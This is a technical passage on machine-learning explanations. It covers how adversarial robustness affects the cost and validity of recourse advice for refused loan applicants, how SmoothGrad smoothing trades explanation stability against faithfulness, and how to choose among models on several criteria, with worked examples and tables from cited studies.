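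The link follows from the definitions, so it holds for neural networks and random forests too. It also holds when robustness and the size of the advised change are measured in different norms. For example, if no change of up to 0.1 per feature can flip the refusal, successful advice must change at least one feature by more than 0.1, so the Euclidean length of the change is also more than 0.1.

Adversarial training affects refused applicants differently because it trains the model to keep predicting the correct label when the input changes slightly. It moves the decision boundary away from applicants who really are bad risks, which makes the advice harder for them to follow, but it pushes the model towards approving good risks it had refused by mistake.

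### Why the search for advice can fail

A common search method, SCFE, looks for a change ζ that brings the score close to a target without being too long. For a linear model with weights w and a gap m between the current score and the target, it minimises

$$(m-w\cdot\zeta)^2+\lambda\|\zeta\|^2$$

where λ sets the penalty on long changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives (m − w·ζ)w = λζ, so ζ must be a multiple of w. Solving for that multiple gives

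$$\zeta=\frac{m}{\lambda+\|w\|^2}\,w,\qquad \|\zeta\|=\frac{|m|\,\|w\|}{\lambda+\|w\|^2}$$

As λ approaches zero, the cost approaches |m|/‖w‖, the distance to the target score. With a larger λ, the advice stops short of the target. Here are the two models from above, with a target of 0.2, so that m = 3.2:

| Weights | λ | Cost of the advice | Score after following it | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
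| (3, 4) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.08 | Yes |
| (1.8, 2.4), more robust | 1 | 0.96 | −0.12 | No |
| (1.8, 2.4), more robust | 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.03 | Yes |

With the same settings, the search returns valid advice for the ordinary model but invalid advice for the robust one. When the penalty is lower, it finds valid advice for the robust model too.

### Cost and validity in experiments

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured both quantities on German Credit, on Adult, which contains census data on income, and on COMPAS, which contains records of defendants released on bail. They trained logistic regressions and small neural networks with perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3, then searched for advice with four methods:

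- SCFE.
- C-CHVAE, which uses a generative model to keep the altered applications realistic.
- Growing Spheres, which tries random changes at increasing distances.
- ROAR, which looks for advice that will survive changes to the model.

Following the advice required larger changes with the robust models on all three datasets, and the difference grew with the budget. Validity fell as the budget grew and, on average, reached zero at budgets above 0.2. Making the networks deeper or wider did not remove the effect.

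The rise in cost is expected from the geometry. The fall in validity is harder to interpret because Krishna and colleagues limited the search's resources. Zero validity means that the methods found no working advice within those limits, and the table above shows how a search can miss advice that exists.

Another possibility is that a large budget leaves a model that hardly distinguishes between applicants. The penalty on large weights that makes saliency maps sparse grows with the budget. If the budget is large compared with the differences between good and bad risks, training can minimize a linear model's loss by shrinking all the weights towards zero, so the model gives almost everyone the same decision. To tell these possibilities apart, an evaluator should run longer searches and report the model's accuracy at each budget.

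The paper's theory adds less than its experiments. It bounds the difference in cost between robust and ordinary models in both directions, so it doesn't prove that robust models have the higher cost. The printed formula for linear models also appears to contain an extra factor of λ, which would make the cost of advice fall to zero as λ approaches zero. The formula for neural networks lacks this factor.

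### Giving each applicant a different budget

Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, object to using one budget for everybody. Under a fixed budget, applicants who are naturally close to approval can't be offered any change smaller than that budget. They tested two alternatives. In adaptive training, each training example has its own budget, which grows when an attack on it fails and shrinks when one succeeds. Max-margin training pushes the decision boundary away from correctly classified examples, up to a set distance.

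They trained seven neural networks on each of three datasets, Adult and two on consumer credit, and searched for advice for 1,000 refused cases per network. With adaptive training, the advice required smaller changes than it did when networks were trained with a fixed attack budget. With max-margin training, the changes were almost the same size as for an ordinary network, but robustness also improved less. Networks trained with a fixed budget resisted attacks within that budget better, though their robustness fell faster beyond it.

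Hardy and colleagues call the max-margin result unintuitive. It seems impossible at first, because a model can't become more robust for a refused applicant without increasing the change that applicant is advised to make. One possible explanation is that they attacked all the test cases but measured the size of the advised changes only for refused applicants, so the network may have become more robust mainly for approved ones.

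The average distance to approval can also stay the same while some applicants have to change much more. If two refused applicants are 0.05 and 0.95 from approval, the average is 0.5, and an attack that can shift each applicant by up to 0.1 flips one of the two decisions. If training changes the distances to 0.2 and 0.8, the average is still 0.5 and the attack flips neither, but the nearer applicant now has to change four times as much to be approved. Hardy and colleagues partly checked for this by counting cases where no feature had to change by 0.05 or more, and found about as many with max-margin training as with ordinary training. Evaluators should still publish the whole distribution of distances.

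### Real improvements and tricks

An attacker's options and an applicant's options can differ. Suppose the first feature in the linear model is savings, which an applicant can build up. The second is years with the current employer, which the applicant can misstate but can't quickly change. Here are two models that both give the applicant a score of −3:

| Weights for savings and years | Smallest change of any kind | Cost of saving more | Cost of misstating the years |
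|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| (4, 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 3.00 |

The model with weights (4, 1) is more robust, and its honest advice takes less effort to follow. However, it may be less accurate if years with an employer help predict repayment.

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve this combination. Their software searches for counterfactuals during training and adjusts the network so that they resemble real examples of the desired class. It reuses the small, unfinished changes from the search as adversarial examples. For features that a person can't change, such as age, it leaves out the penalty for unrealistic values, which should make the network rely more on the other features.

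The networks were much more robust than ordinary ones. With certain features held fixed, the cost of advice fell by about 19% on average over nine datasets, but the results varied widely. These are the four real tabular datasets, with age held fixed:

| Dataset | Change in cost | Validity, ordinary training | Validity, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −4% (not significant) | 99% | 70% |
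| California housing | −44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | +18% | 100% | 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −66% | 100% | 97% |

The housing result is the best evidence that a robust model can give advice that requires smaller changes, since validity did not fall. The changes shrank more on Give Me Some Credit, but that result is less convincing because the network became clearly less accurate on unchanged data and, by one measure, relied more on age than the ordinary network did. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the changes grew on the credit card data because advice that resembles real cases requires larger ones. They also note that validity can improve with a longer search.

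Some advice is easy to follow but not worth keeping. Hardy and colleagues argue that a lender should never suggest a change that alters the model's decision without making the applicant more likely to repay, because both sides would then bear the risk of a bad loan. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that selects people for programming jobs and has learned that good programmers are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A rejected applicant might be told to post there every day, but could use software to do this automatically without becoming a better programmer.

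Part of the extra distance that Krishna and colleagues measured may therefore come from the loss of such tricks. Distance alone doesn't show whether a change is a trick or a real improvement. To find out whether robustness hurt applicants, an evaluator has to compare the sizes of changes that would also improve the real outcome, such as repayment.

### Advice that survives small errors

Even valid advice can fail if the applicant's details turn out slightly different. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that, under common assumptions, the advice that requires the least change always has this weakness, because it takes the applicant exactly to the decision boundary. In the paper's experiments, errors between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough to turn an approval back into a refusal.

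For a linear model whose features can change independently, advice can allow for errors of up to ε in Euclidean length by aiming for a score that clears the threshold by ε times the length of the weight vector. With weights (3, 4) and an ε of 0.1, the applicant must reach a score of 0.5 instead of 0, which increases the required change from 0.6 to 0.7. This margin can still be too small. In the Adult data, a tenth of a standard deviation of age is 1.36 years, which would not cover an applicant who takes two years to follow the advice.

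Robustness around refused applicants makes advice harder to follow, but robustness around approved applicants can help advice survive such errors. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that advice can survive them only if the model robustly approves at least one applicant, whose profile the others can then work toward.

They also trained models to rely more on features that people can change and, using a technique from adversarial robustness research, to behave almost linearly near each training example. Compared with ordinary training, this let the search find lasting advice for more people, and the advice generally required similar or smaller changes. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two of the five datasets but not on the other three, so the lender bears part of the burden through a less accurate model.

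### Advice that survives a new model

When a lender retrains its model, the new model may reject an applicant who did exactly what the old one required. Researchers call advice that avoids this *robust recourse*, though "robust" here describes the advice and not the model. Robust recourse also differs from stability, because the advice for later applicants may change completely while the new model still accepts those who followed the old advice.

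Advice that stays valid under a future model usually requires larger changes from the applicant. Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, plotted this trade-off for synthetic data, German Credit and American small-business loans. To imitate a future model, they trained one on a shifted version of each dataset. Their method often achieved higher validity than ROAR with smaller changes, but the changes required could grow sharply as validity approached 100%. A lender that insists on near-certainty may therefore ask much more of every applicant to protect the few whose advice would otherwise fail.

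Kayastha and colleagues suggest making robust advice more useful by predicting the next model. A lender that plans to tighten its criteria, for example, could base its advice on the tighter criteria instead of preparing for every possible change. Relying entirely on a wrong prediction made the advice much worse, so their method lets the lender choose how much to rely on the prediction.

How much less useful the advice becomes also depends on which model changes it must remain valid under. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, compared a limit on the change in each weight (ℓ∞) with a limit on the total change over all weights (ℓ1). Suppose an application has 28 features, each with a value of 1, and the limit is 0.5. The score can fall by 14 if the limit applies to each weight separately, but by only 0.5 if it applies to the total change.

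Kyaw and colleagues report a "price" that combines the cost of the advice with a penalty for a poor score under the worst allowed model. For a neural network on German Credit, with a limit of 0.1 on changes to the model, the price was about 65 under ℓ∞ and 1.6 under ℓ1. Much of this difference comes from the weaker guarantee under ℓ1, because the ℓ∞ limit allows every change that the ℓ1 limit does, and more.

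Neither guarantee necessarily covers the model a lender will use next. When Kyaw and colleagues tested advice for small-business loans on a model trained on data from a different period, their method did best at high levels of validity, but ROAR offered the better trade-off at lower levels. They suspect that the new model differed from the old one by more than their limit allowed.

*Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) supports this concern with a broader comparison of six methods for lasting advice and two ordinary ones, on four datasets and eight kinds of model change. The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of change, and guarantees for small changes in the weights were of little use in predicting what happened after retraining. The paper also warns against reading a survival rate without the distance and the share of applicants who receive any advice. If a method advises only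 40 of 100 refused applicants and 38 of them would still be approved after retraining, its survival rate is 95%, but it has helped only 38 of the 100.

A more direct approach is to retrain the model many times, with different data samples, random starts and settings, and keep only advice that most of the resulting models accept. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) builds this requirement into the search and also looks for changes that are small and realistic. With few models, the estimated share that accept is rough. If 18 of 20 retrained models accept an application, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 70% to 97%. The estimate also covers only the kinds of retraining that the lender has tried. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes similar guarantees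 for random forests, the type of model that refused the German loan. Other methods in the survey give the applicant a region of acceptable values instead of a single point.

### Advice that changes the next model

If many people follow the same advice, they change the data used to train the next model. König and colleagues simulated this with college admissions data, using a model that predicted students' first-year grades. The standard counterfactual advice was to change a feature that reflects ability without causing it, like the GitHub activity in the hiring example. When the researchers retrained the model on data that included people who had followed this advice, the acceptance rate among those people fell by nearly 80%. The rate did not fall for people who had followed advice to change a cause of good grades. The researchers had deliberately made the ineffective change easier, so the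 size of the fall is not an estimate for real admissions.

Advice to make a real improvement can also fail this way. In another of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified for a job, and the model accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor much GitHub activity, and advises them to get a degree. None of them are qualified before getting the degree, and 18% are afterward. The model can't tell them apart from the earlier graduates. If they make up a fifth of the data for retraining, only about 43% of all applicants with this profile are qualified, so the new model rejects them all, including graduates who never needed the advice. The employer could prevent this by removing GitHub activity from the model, but the model might then predict less accurately who is qualified.

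## When a more stable explanation is less faithful

A developer who can't retrain a model can still make its explanations more stable by smoothing them, which means averaging the explanations of many similar inputs. Similar applicants then get similar explanations, but each explanation also reflects how the model treats applications that nobody submitted. Researchers disagree about whether smoothing makes explanations less faithful, largely because they compare them with different things.

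### How SmoothGrad works

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise z added:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(x+z)\big]$$

The standard deviation σ determines how far the noisy copies spread around the input.

Suppose a credit model adds one point of risk for each year a loan runs past four years, and nothing for shorter loans. If x is the loan's length in years minus four, the model is f(x) = max(0, x), and its gradient is 1 for loans longer than four years and 0 for shorter ones. One applicant's loan is about five weeks over four years (x = 0.1) and another's is about five weeks under (x = −0.1). SmoothGrad equals the share of noisy copies that land above four years, which is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function.

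| Noise σ | Explanation at x = 0.1 | Explanation at x = −0.1 | Difference between the two | Distance of each from its true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

As the noise grows, the two explanations converge, and each moves further from the model's true gradient for that applicant. With noise of 1, both applicants are told that an extra year adds about half a point. For small changes, the model actually adds a full point per year for one applicant and nothing for the other.

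The same noise can change the explanation for one input a lot and for another not at all. For a loan two years over the limit, noise of 0.1 changes nothing, because practically every noisy copy is also over the limit. A developer therefore can't tell from σ alone how much smoothing has changed the explanations. The software also has to estimate the average from a limited number of copies. The estimate of 0.84 would typically be off by about 0.03 with 200 copies and about 0.12 with 10, so a small sample brings back some of the instability that smoothing removes.

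Yeh and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad is also the ordinary gradient of a different model, one that averages the original model's scores over many noisy copies of each applicant's data. If the original model is continuous, SmoothGrad describes that averaged score exactly. The mismatch arises when the lender uses the original model to make decisions and the averaged one to explain them.

### What the theorems prove

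In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) studied stability under retraining by training networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and comparing their saliency maps for the same photograph. The SmoothGrad maps were more alike across the networks than the plain gradient maps were, but they also looked quite different from the plain gradient maps.

Their theory puts a limit on each effect. The limit on how much a map can change when one training example changes gets smaller as σ grows. Meanwhile, the limit on the expected distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient gets larger:

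$$\text{fidelity error}\le\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

Here m is the number of input features and Λ depends on the size of the network's weights. √m is about 4.5 for a loan application with 20 features, but about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. The same noise can therefore move a photograph much further than a loan application.

Both results are upper limits, so they don't prove that the actual errors follow the same pattern. The gain in stability may also be smaller than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction describes an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, but the theorem raises this factor to a power below 1 that depends on the training procedure. If that power is ½, doubling the noise lowers the limit by 29% rather than 50%.

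Ye and Farnia define fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed map. The plain gradient is perfectly faithful by this definition, so smoothing can never improve fidelity.

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that the stability of explanations depends on how robust the model is, so a robust model already has stable explanations. For other models, they prove that combining the model with a kernel, a form of local averaging, gives strictly more stable explanations. However, an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more stable. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and argue that it applies to any model. Their experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures support the theory.

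Whether a robust model also has stable explanations depends on what "robust" means. Take a model with the score 5 + 0.01 sin(1000x) that approves anyone who scores above 0. Its decisions are perfectly robust because no change in x can flip them, and the score never moves by more than 0.02. Yet the gradient is 10 cos(1000x), which can swing from 10 to −10 when x changes by only about 0.003, so it is useless as an explanation. Stable gradients require a model with low curvature, meaning that the gradient changes slowly as x changes.

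An experiment by Chen supports the same conclusion. Chen compared many models, from weakly to strongly robust against attacks, and concluded that a flat loss around the input protects a model's predictions, but that adjusting this flatness is the wrong way to make explanations stable.

### Smoothing removes fine detail

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trace the grain in plain gradient maps to the network itself. They describe a network's score as a sum of slow and fast waves, where the fast waves represent abrupt changes in the score when pixel values change slightly. They prove that when neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, a network with more of these abrupt changes has a grainier gradient map.

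SmoothGrad acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow waves and removes fast ones. If the model is f(x) = sin(ωx), smoothing multiplies its gradient by exp(−ω²σ²/2). With σ = 0.1, the gradient keeps 99.5% of its size at ω = 1, 61% at ω = 10, and only 1% at ω = 30. The smoothed map looks cleaner because it no longer shows the network's reliance on fine detail.

Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting mismatch the *explanation gap*. If f̃ is the smoother model that the explanation really describes, the gap is the squared distance between the two gradients, added up over the data:

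$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f)=\int\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx$$

Explanation methods rarely specify f̃, so the gap is estimated from the *expected frequency* of the maps, which measures how fine their patterns are. For a small network trained on ten ImageNet classes, the expected frequency was 0.390 for the plain gradient, 0.286 for SmoothGrad and 0.293 for Grad-CAM, in the paper's units. The estimated gap was therefore about 0.10 for both SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. It was only 0.007 for Integrated Gradients, but that method's maps were as grainy as the plain gradient's.

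The gap varied greatly between networks. For SmoothGrad, it was 0.017 on a ResNet-50 and 0.001 on a vision transformer, whose plain gradient was already less grainy than the ResNet's. Training the small network with a smoother activation function lowered the plain gradient's expected frequency to 0.202 and removed the gap.

This estimate measures how much detail a method removes, but not where the highlights are. If a faulty method moved a highlight from the lung to the hospital's printed label without changing its shape, the expected frequency would stay the same and the estimated gap would be zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider this insensitivity to shifts an advantage, but it means a small gap can't establish that a heatmap is faithful.

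### Faithful at a point or over a neighbourhood

Yeh and colleagues argued in 2019 that stability and faithfulness need not conflict. They measured stability by maximum sensitivity and faithfulness by infidelity, the error in predicting how the output responds to changes in the input. Lower is better for both, and each figure below is an average over 50 images. For ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they first multiplied the gradient by the pixel values.

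| Dataset | Sensitivity, plain gradient | Sensitivity, SmoothGrad | Infidelity, plain gradient | Infidelity, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

On MNIST, infidelity and sensitivity both fell by more than half. On each of the other datasets, only one measure clearly improved, though neither got worse. Yeh and colleagues then increased the smoothing radius for the MNIST gradients from 0.1 to 2.0. Sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity first fell and then gradually rose.

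They use an artificial model to show how smoothing can make an explanation more faithful. The model's output depends on two features, a and b, but only one matters at a time, in alternating narrow bands. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b is irrelevant. Yet raising b by 4 raises the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts a rise of 2.

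These results seem to contradict Ye and Farnia's, but the two papers measure faithfulness differently. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the real conflict is between fidelity to the model at one point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood.

In the credit model, for example, the three explanations for the applicant at x = 0.1 were 1 without smoothing, 0.84 with noise of 0.1 and 0.54 with noise of 1. An evaluator can test them by changing the loan's length by random amounts and measuring the infidelity. The table divides each result by the variance of the changes to make the rows comparable.

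| Standard deviation of the test changes | Plain gradient (1) | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 (0.84) | SmoothGrad, σ = 1 (0.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The plain gradient is best for tiny changes, and the most heavily smoothed explanation is best for large ones. Yeh and colleagues' formula for the attribution with the lowest infidelity implies that if the test changes follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every feature, the best attribution is SmoothGrad with noise of exactly that spread, and smoothing less or more increases infidelity. This probably explains the fall and rise on MNIST, although the noise and the test changes in that experiment followed other distributions.

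An evaluator could therefore conclude that smoothing made an explanation more faithful or less faithful by choosing the size of the test changes. A claim that it made the explanation more faithful means little without that size.

Yeh and colleagues also prove that smoothing can lower infidelity, but the guarantee has demanding conditions. It limits the smoothed explanation's infidelity to the average infidelity of the unsmoothed explanations nearby, multiplied by

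$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

C₁ is small when the model's responses to the test changes vary little across the neighbourhood, relative to the errors in the explanations. C₂ is small when those errors point in different directions and cancel out. Smoothing therefore helps most when a model behaves steadily but its gradient is erratic, as in the example with alternating bands. If C₁ is 0.01, the multiplier is C₂/0.8, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if C₂ is below 0.8. The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to about 0.71, but the formula divides by zero at 0.25, so the guarantee covers fewer cases than the paper claims.

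### A smoother model reduces both errors

Explanations can also become more stable because the model has less curvature, and then there may be no trade-off between stability and faithfulness. Take the model f(x) = ½Lx², where L is the curvature and the gradient is Lx. Changing x by r changes the gradient by Lr, which is the instability. Using the gradient to predict the resulting change in output gives an error of ½Lr². With r = 0.5, reducing L from 2 to 1 cuts the instability from 1 to 0.5 and the prediction error from 0.25 to 0.125. A model with no curvature is linear, so its gradient is perfectly stable. Subhash and colleagues note that the gradient is also completely faithful in this case.

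Yeh and colleagues argue that adversarial training reduces curvature. They show that its objective is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties on the gradient's size and on the curvature. This makes the effect plausible but doesn't prove it, because adversarial training doesn't minimise that upper bound.

One paper compared the explanations of an ordinary MNIST network with those of an adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues. For the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Both errors also fell for the seven other methods compared, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The size of the improvement in sensitivity is uncertain, because the paper's main results give 0.56, not 2.32, for what appears to be the same ordinary network and method.

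The drop in infidelity may also come partly from the scale of the network's outputs. Infidelity is a squared error in the units of the output, so a network with scores 2.6 times smaller would show roughly the same drop even if its explanations were no better. Evaluators comparing two models should therefore divide each model's infidelity by the average squared change in its output.

### Setting the balance openly

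Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, object that SmoothGrad's noise setting gives a user no clear control over the balance between faithfulness and stability. Their method instead searches directly for the explanations that minimise a weighted sum of several errors. For the two applicants on either side of the four-year limit, with explanations e₁ and e₂, a simple version would minimise

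$$(e_1-1)^2+(e_2-0)^2+\lambda(e_1-e_2)^2$$

The first two terms penalise distance from the true gradients of 1 and 0, and the last penalises the difference between the applicants' explanations. At the solution, that difference is 1/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 0, the explanations are the true gradients. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and with λ = 2, they are 0.60 and 0.40.

The weight λ explicitly sets how much stability counts relative to faithfulness. Reproducing SmoothGrad's explanations for these applicants would require a λ of about 0.23 for noise of 0.1 and 5.8 for noise of 1. A developer who chose noise of 1 would in effect give stability almost six times the weight of faithfulness, perhaps without realising it.

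The method can also penalise explanations that are complicated, or that give very different values to similar features, such as neighbouring pixels. One version explains a known set of inputs together. Another explains inputs that arrive one at a time. It uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical technique, to treat the model's gradients as noisy measurements of a smoother explanation.

Explaining inputs together has a drawback for individual decisions, because each person's explanation can depend on who else is in the group. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a third applicant, also just under the limit, joins the other two. If the method gives equal weight to every pair, the first applicant's explanation falls from 0.75 to 0.60, although neither the model nor her application has changed. A lender that must state the actual reasons for a refusal would find this hard to defend. The weights also don't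 define faithfulness, so someone still has to choose between matching the gradient at a point and predicting the effect of larger changes.

Before choosing weights, an evaluator may want to know whether two criteria conflict for a particular input. Decker and Tresp (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, propose an index that measures this conflict for each input. They also use eigen-analysis to identify the parts of an attribution where the trade-off is concentrated. They tested both tools on image classifiers and note that even different versions of the same metric can lead to inconsistent conclusions.

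A conflict between faithfulness and stability may affect only part of an explanation. The conflict that Caraker and colleagues found in rankings of interchangeable features, for example, concerns only how attribution is divided between those features. If retraining changes the attributions for income and debt-to-income ratio from (3, 0) to (0, 3), their total is still 3, so an explanation that reports only the total can be both faithful and stable.

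### Which kind of faithfulness a user needs

For debugging, Ye and Farnia recommend putting fidelity (faithfulness at the input being explained) ahead of stability. For example, if a network misread one scan because of a faint artefact, smoothing could remove the artefact from the heatmap. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but answered "what if" questions better with stable ones.

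A refused applicant usually needs to know the effect of a fairly large change, but smoothing may average over the wrong changes. For the applicant whose loan is 0.1 years over the limit, shortening it by a year would lower the risk by only 0.1 points, while lengthening it by a year would raise the risk by 1 point. SmoothGrad with noise of 1 gives 0.54, which is close to the average of the two and wrong for both. She only wants to know the effect of shortening the loan, which the lender can find by running the shorter loan through the model.

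A small experiment by Yeh and colleagues also suggests that an explanation should match the user's question. They trained two models to distinguish birds from frogs using pictures with captions. One model relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and had to work out whether each model had used the picture or the caption, so guessing would be right half the time.

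| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Attribution optimised for removing one half | 0.00 | 88% |

Smoothing lowered infidelity by almost a third, but people still did no better than chance. With only 32 answers per explanation, the study could have missed a modest benefit from smoothing, but the last explanation's advantage is so large that it is unlikely to be an accident. Yeh and colleagues designed that explanation to predict what would happen if either the picture or the caption were removed, which was almost exactly what the participants needed to know.

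## Choosing a system on both criteria and reporting the choice

An evaluator needs to know what a system is for before choosing one, because systems, like single explanations, suit some uses better than others. A lender, for instance, may have to give up some accuracy to get a more robust model, and refused applicants may have to do more to get a different decision from that model. The lender should decide how much accuracy it will give up, and how much more it will require of applicants, before it knows which candidate those limits favour.

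### A procedure for choosing

A candidate here means a model together with its explanation method and display, since changing any of these can change the results. The evaluator can choose among candidates in six steps:

1. List the criteria, rank them by importance, and set a minimum level wherever the use demands one.
2. Measure every candidate on the same inputs, with the same attacks and the same perturbations.
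3. Discard a candidate if another one is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.
4. Discard any candidate that falls below a minimum level.
5. Weigh up the remaining candidates by deciding how much of one criterion is worth giving up for another.
6. Repeat the comparison with other reasonable weights, and with scores that differ by as much as measurement error allows.

For the first step, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* recommends consulting the model's developers, its users and the people it makes decisions about. It also recommends remeasuring every criterion after each change to the system.

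The third step requires no judgement about which criterion matters more. The remaining candidates form the *Pareto frontier*, where choosing a candidate that is better on one criterion means accepting a worse result on another. But this step uses only the criteria that were measured, so if nobody measured usefulness, it may remove the candidate whose explanations help people most.

### Three networks and no overall winner

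*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports enough measurements to try this out. The researchers trained three versions of the same kind of network on CIFAR-10: one normally, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and a smoothing step inside the network. Unlike SmoothGrad, this step changes the model itself.

The smoothing acts on *feature maps*, grids of numbers in which a network records where it has found a pattern. After the first block of layers, the software blurs each feature map A with a filter G, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights W, and adds the result to the originals:

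$$A_{\text{new}} = A + W\,G(A)$$

The blur is meant to dampen small fluctuations inside the network that make the gradient erratic. Adding the original maps back preserves detail needed for classification.

These are the results on CIFAR-10, with the plain gradient as the explanation:

| Criterion | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
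| Clean accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity (Gini index, higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Output-side instability (ROS, lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Faithfulness (ROAD, higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| "Sufficient information", rated from 1 to 5 | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |

Each rating covers both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The attack was PGD. The paper gives a perturbation budget of 0.1 for training on CIFAR-10, about three times the usual 8/255, and no separate budget for testing, so its accuracies under attack are not comparable with those on RobustBench.

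Each network is best on at least one measure, so the third step eliminates none of them. The ordinary network has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest output-side instability. The adversarially trained network is slightly ahead on sparsity and accuracy under attack, and the smoothed network is slightly ahead on faithfulness and ratings.

The instability scores deserve less weight than the others because dividing by the change in the output puts robust models at a disadvantage. The researchers also added noise that left the predicted label unchanged and compared the maps directly using SSIM. The ordinary network had the least stable maps by this measure, and the smoothed network had the most stable. SSIM is the better measure for an evaluator who wants to know how much the displayed map changes. When it is used, the ordinary network leads only on clean accuracy.

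The minimum levels affect the choice much more. If the use requires at least 85% clean accuracy, only the ordinary network qualifies, and almost any attack defeats it. If the use also requires 50% accuracy under attack, no network qualifies, and the evaluator should report that. A developer could then try a larger network or more training data, but lowering the minimum after seeing the results would defeat its purpose.

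Changing the explanation method may improve faithfulness more than changing the model. On the ordinary network, Integrated Gradients had a ROAD score of 0.42, compared with 0.20 for the plain gradient. Adversarial training raised the plain gradient's score only to 0.23. With both changes, the score was 0.49. A developer who mainly wants more faithful explanations should therefore compare methods before retraining the model.

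### How much clean accuracy is robustness worth?

Weights are easier to defend when they stand for something in the world. For clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, the weight can be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. If that share is a, the two networks' overall accuracies on CIFAR-10 are

$$90.9(1-a)+4.8a \quad\text{and}\quad 80.5(1-a)+54.3a$$

with the ordinary network first. They are equal when a is about 17%, and above that the adversarially trained network makes fewer mistakes. The same calculation gives very different answers for the three datasets in the paper:

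| Dataset | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy under attack gained (points) | Share of attacked inputs at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.0 | 58.2 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.4 | 49.5 | 17% |
| ImageNette (ten easy classes from ImageNet) | 25.5 | 10.6 | 71% |

On ImageNette, adversarial training made the model misclassify an additional quarter of the test images and protected few of the rest from attack. Hardly any use would justify that tradeoff, although the paper's conclusions about sparser maps apply to ImageNette too. The weak result may come from the training settings, because the perturbation budget was only 1/255 and the step size was twice that.

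The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful and that real attacks are as strong as those in the test. If a mistake under attack is five times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even share on CIFAR-10 falls from 17% to about 4%. A company that filters phishing links might find that share realistic, but a program that sorts holiday photographs probably faces no attackers.

Explanations have no equally natural weight, but an evaluator can ask how much users' decisions would have to improve with a better explanation to make up for the lost accuracy. Suppose a model's clean accuracy falls by ten percentage points, but clearer maps help users correct some of its mistakes. For the final decisions to be as good as before, the maps must lead users to correct a net of at least ten more cases in every hundred. Only a study of users' decisions could show whether they do.

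### Are the remaining differences real?

Suppose the application requires at least 80% accuracy on clean inputs and 50% under attack. These requirements rule out the ordinary network and leave two candidates that are almost equal on everything except the ratings.

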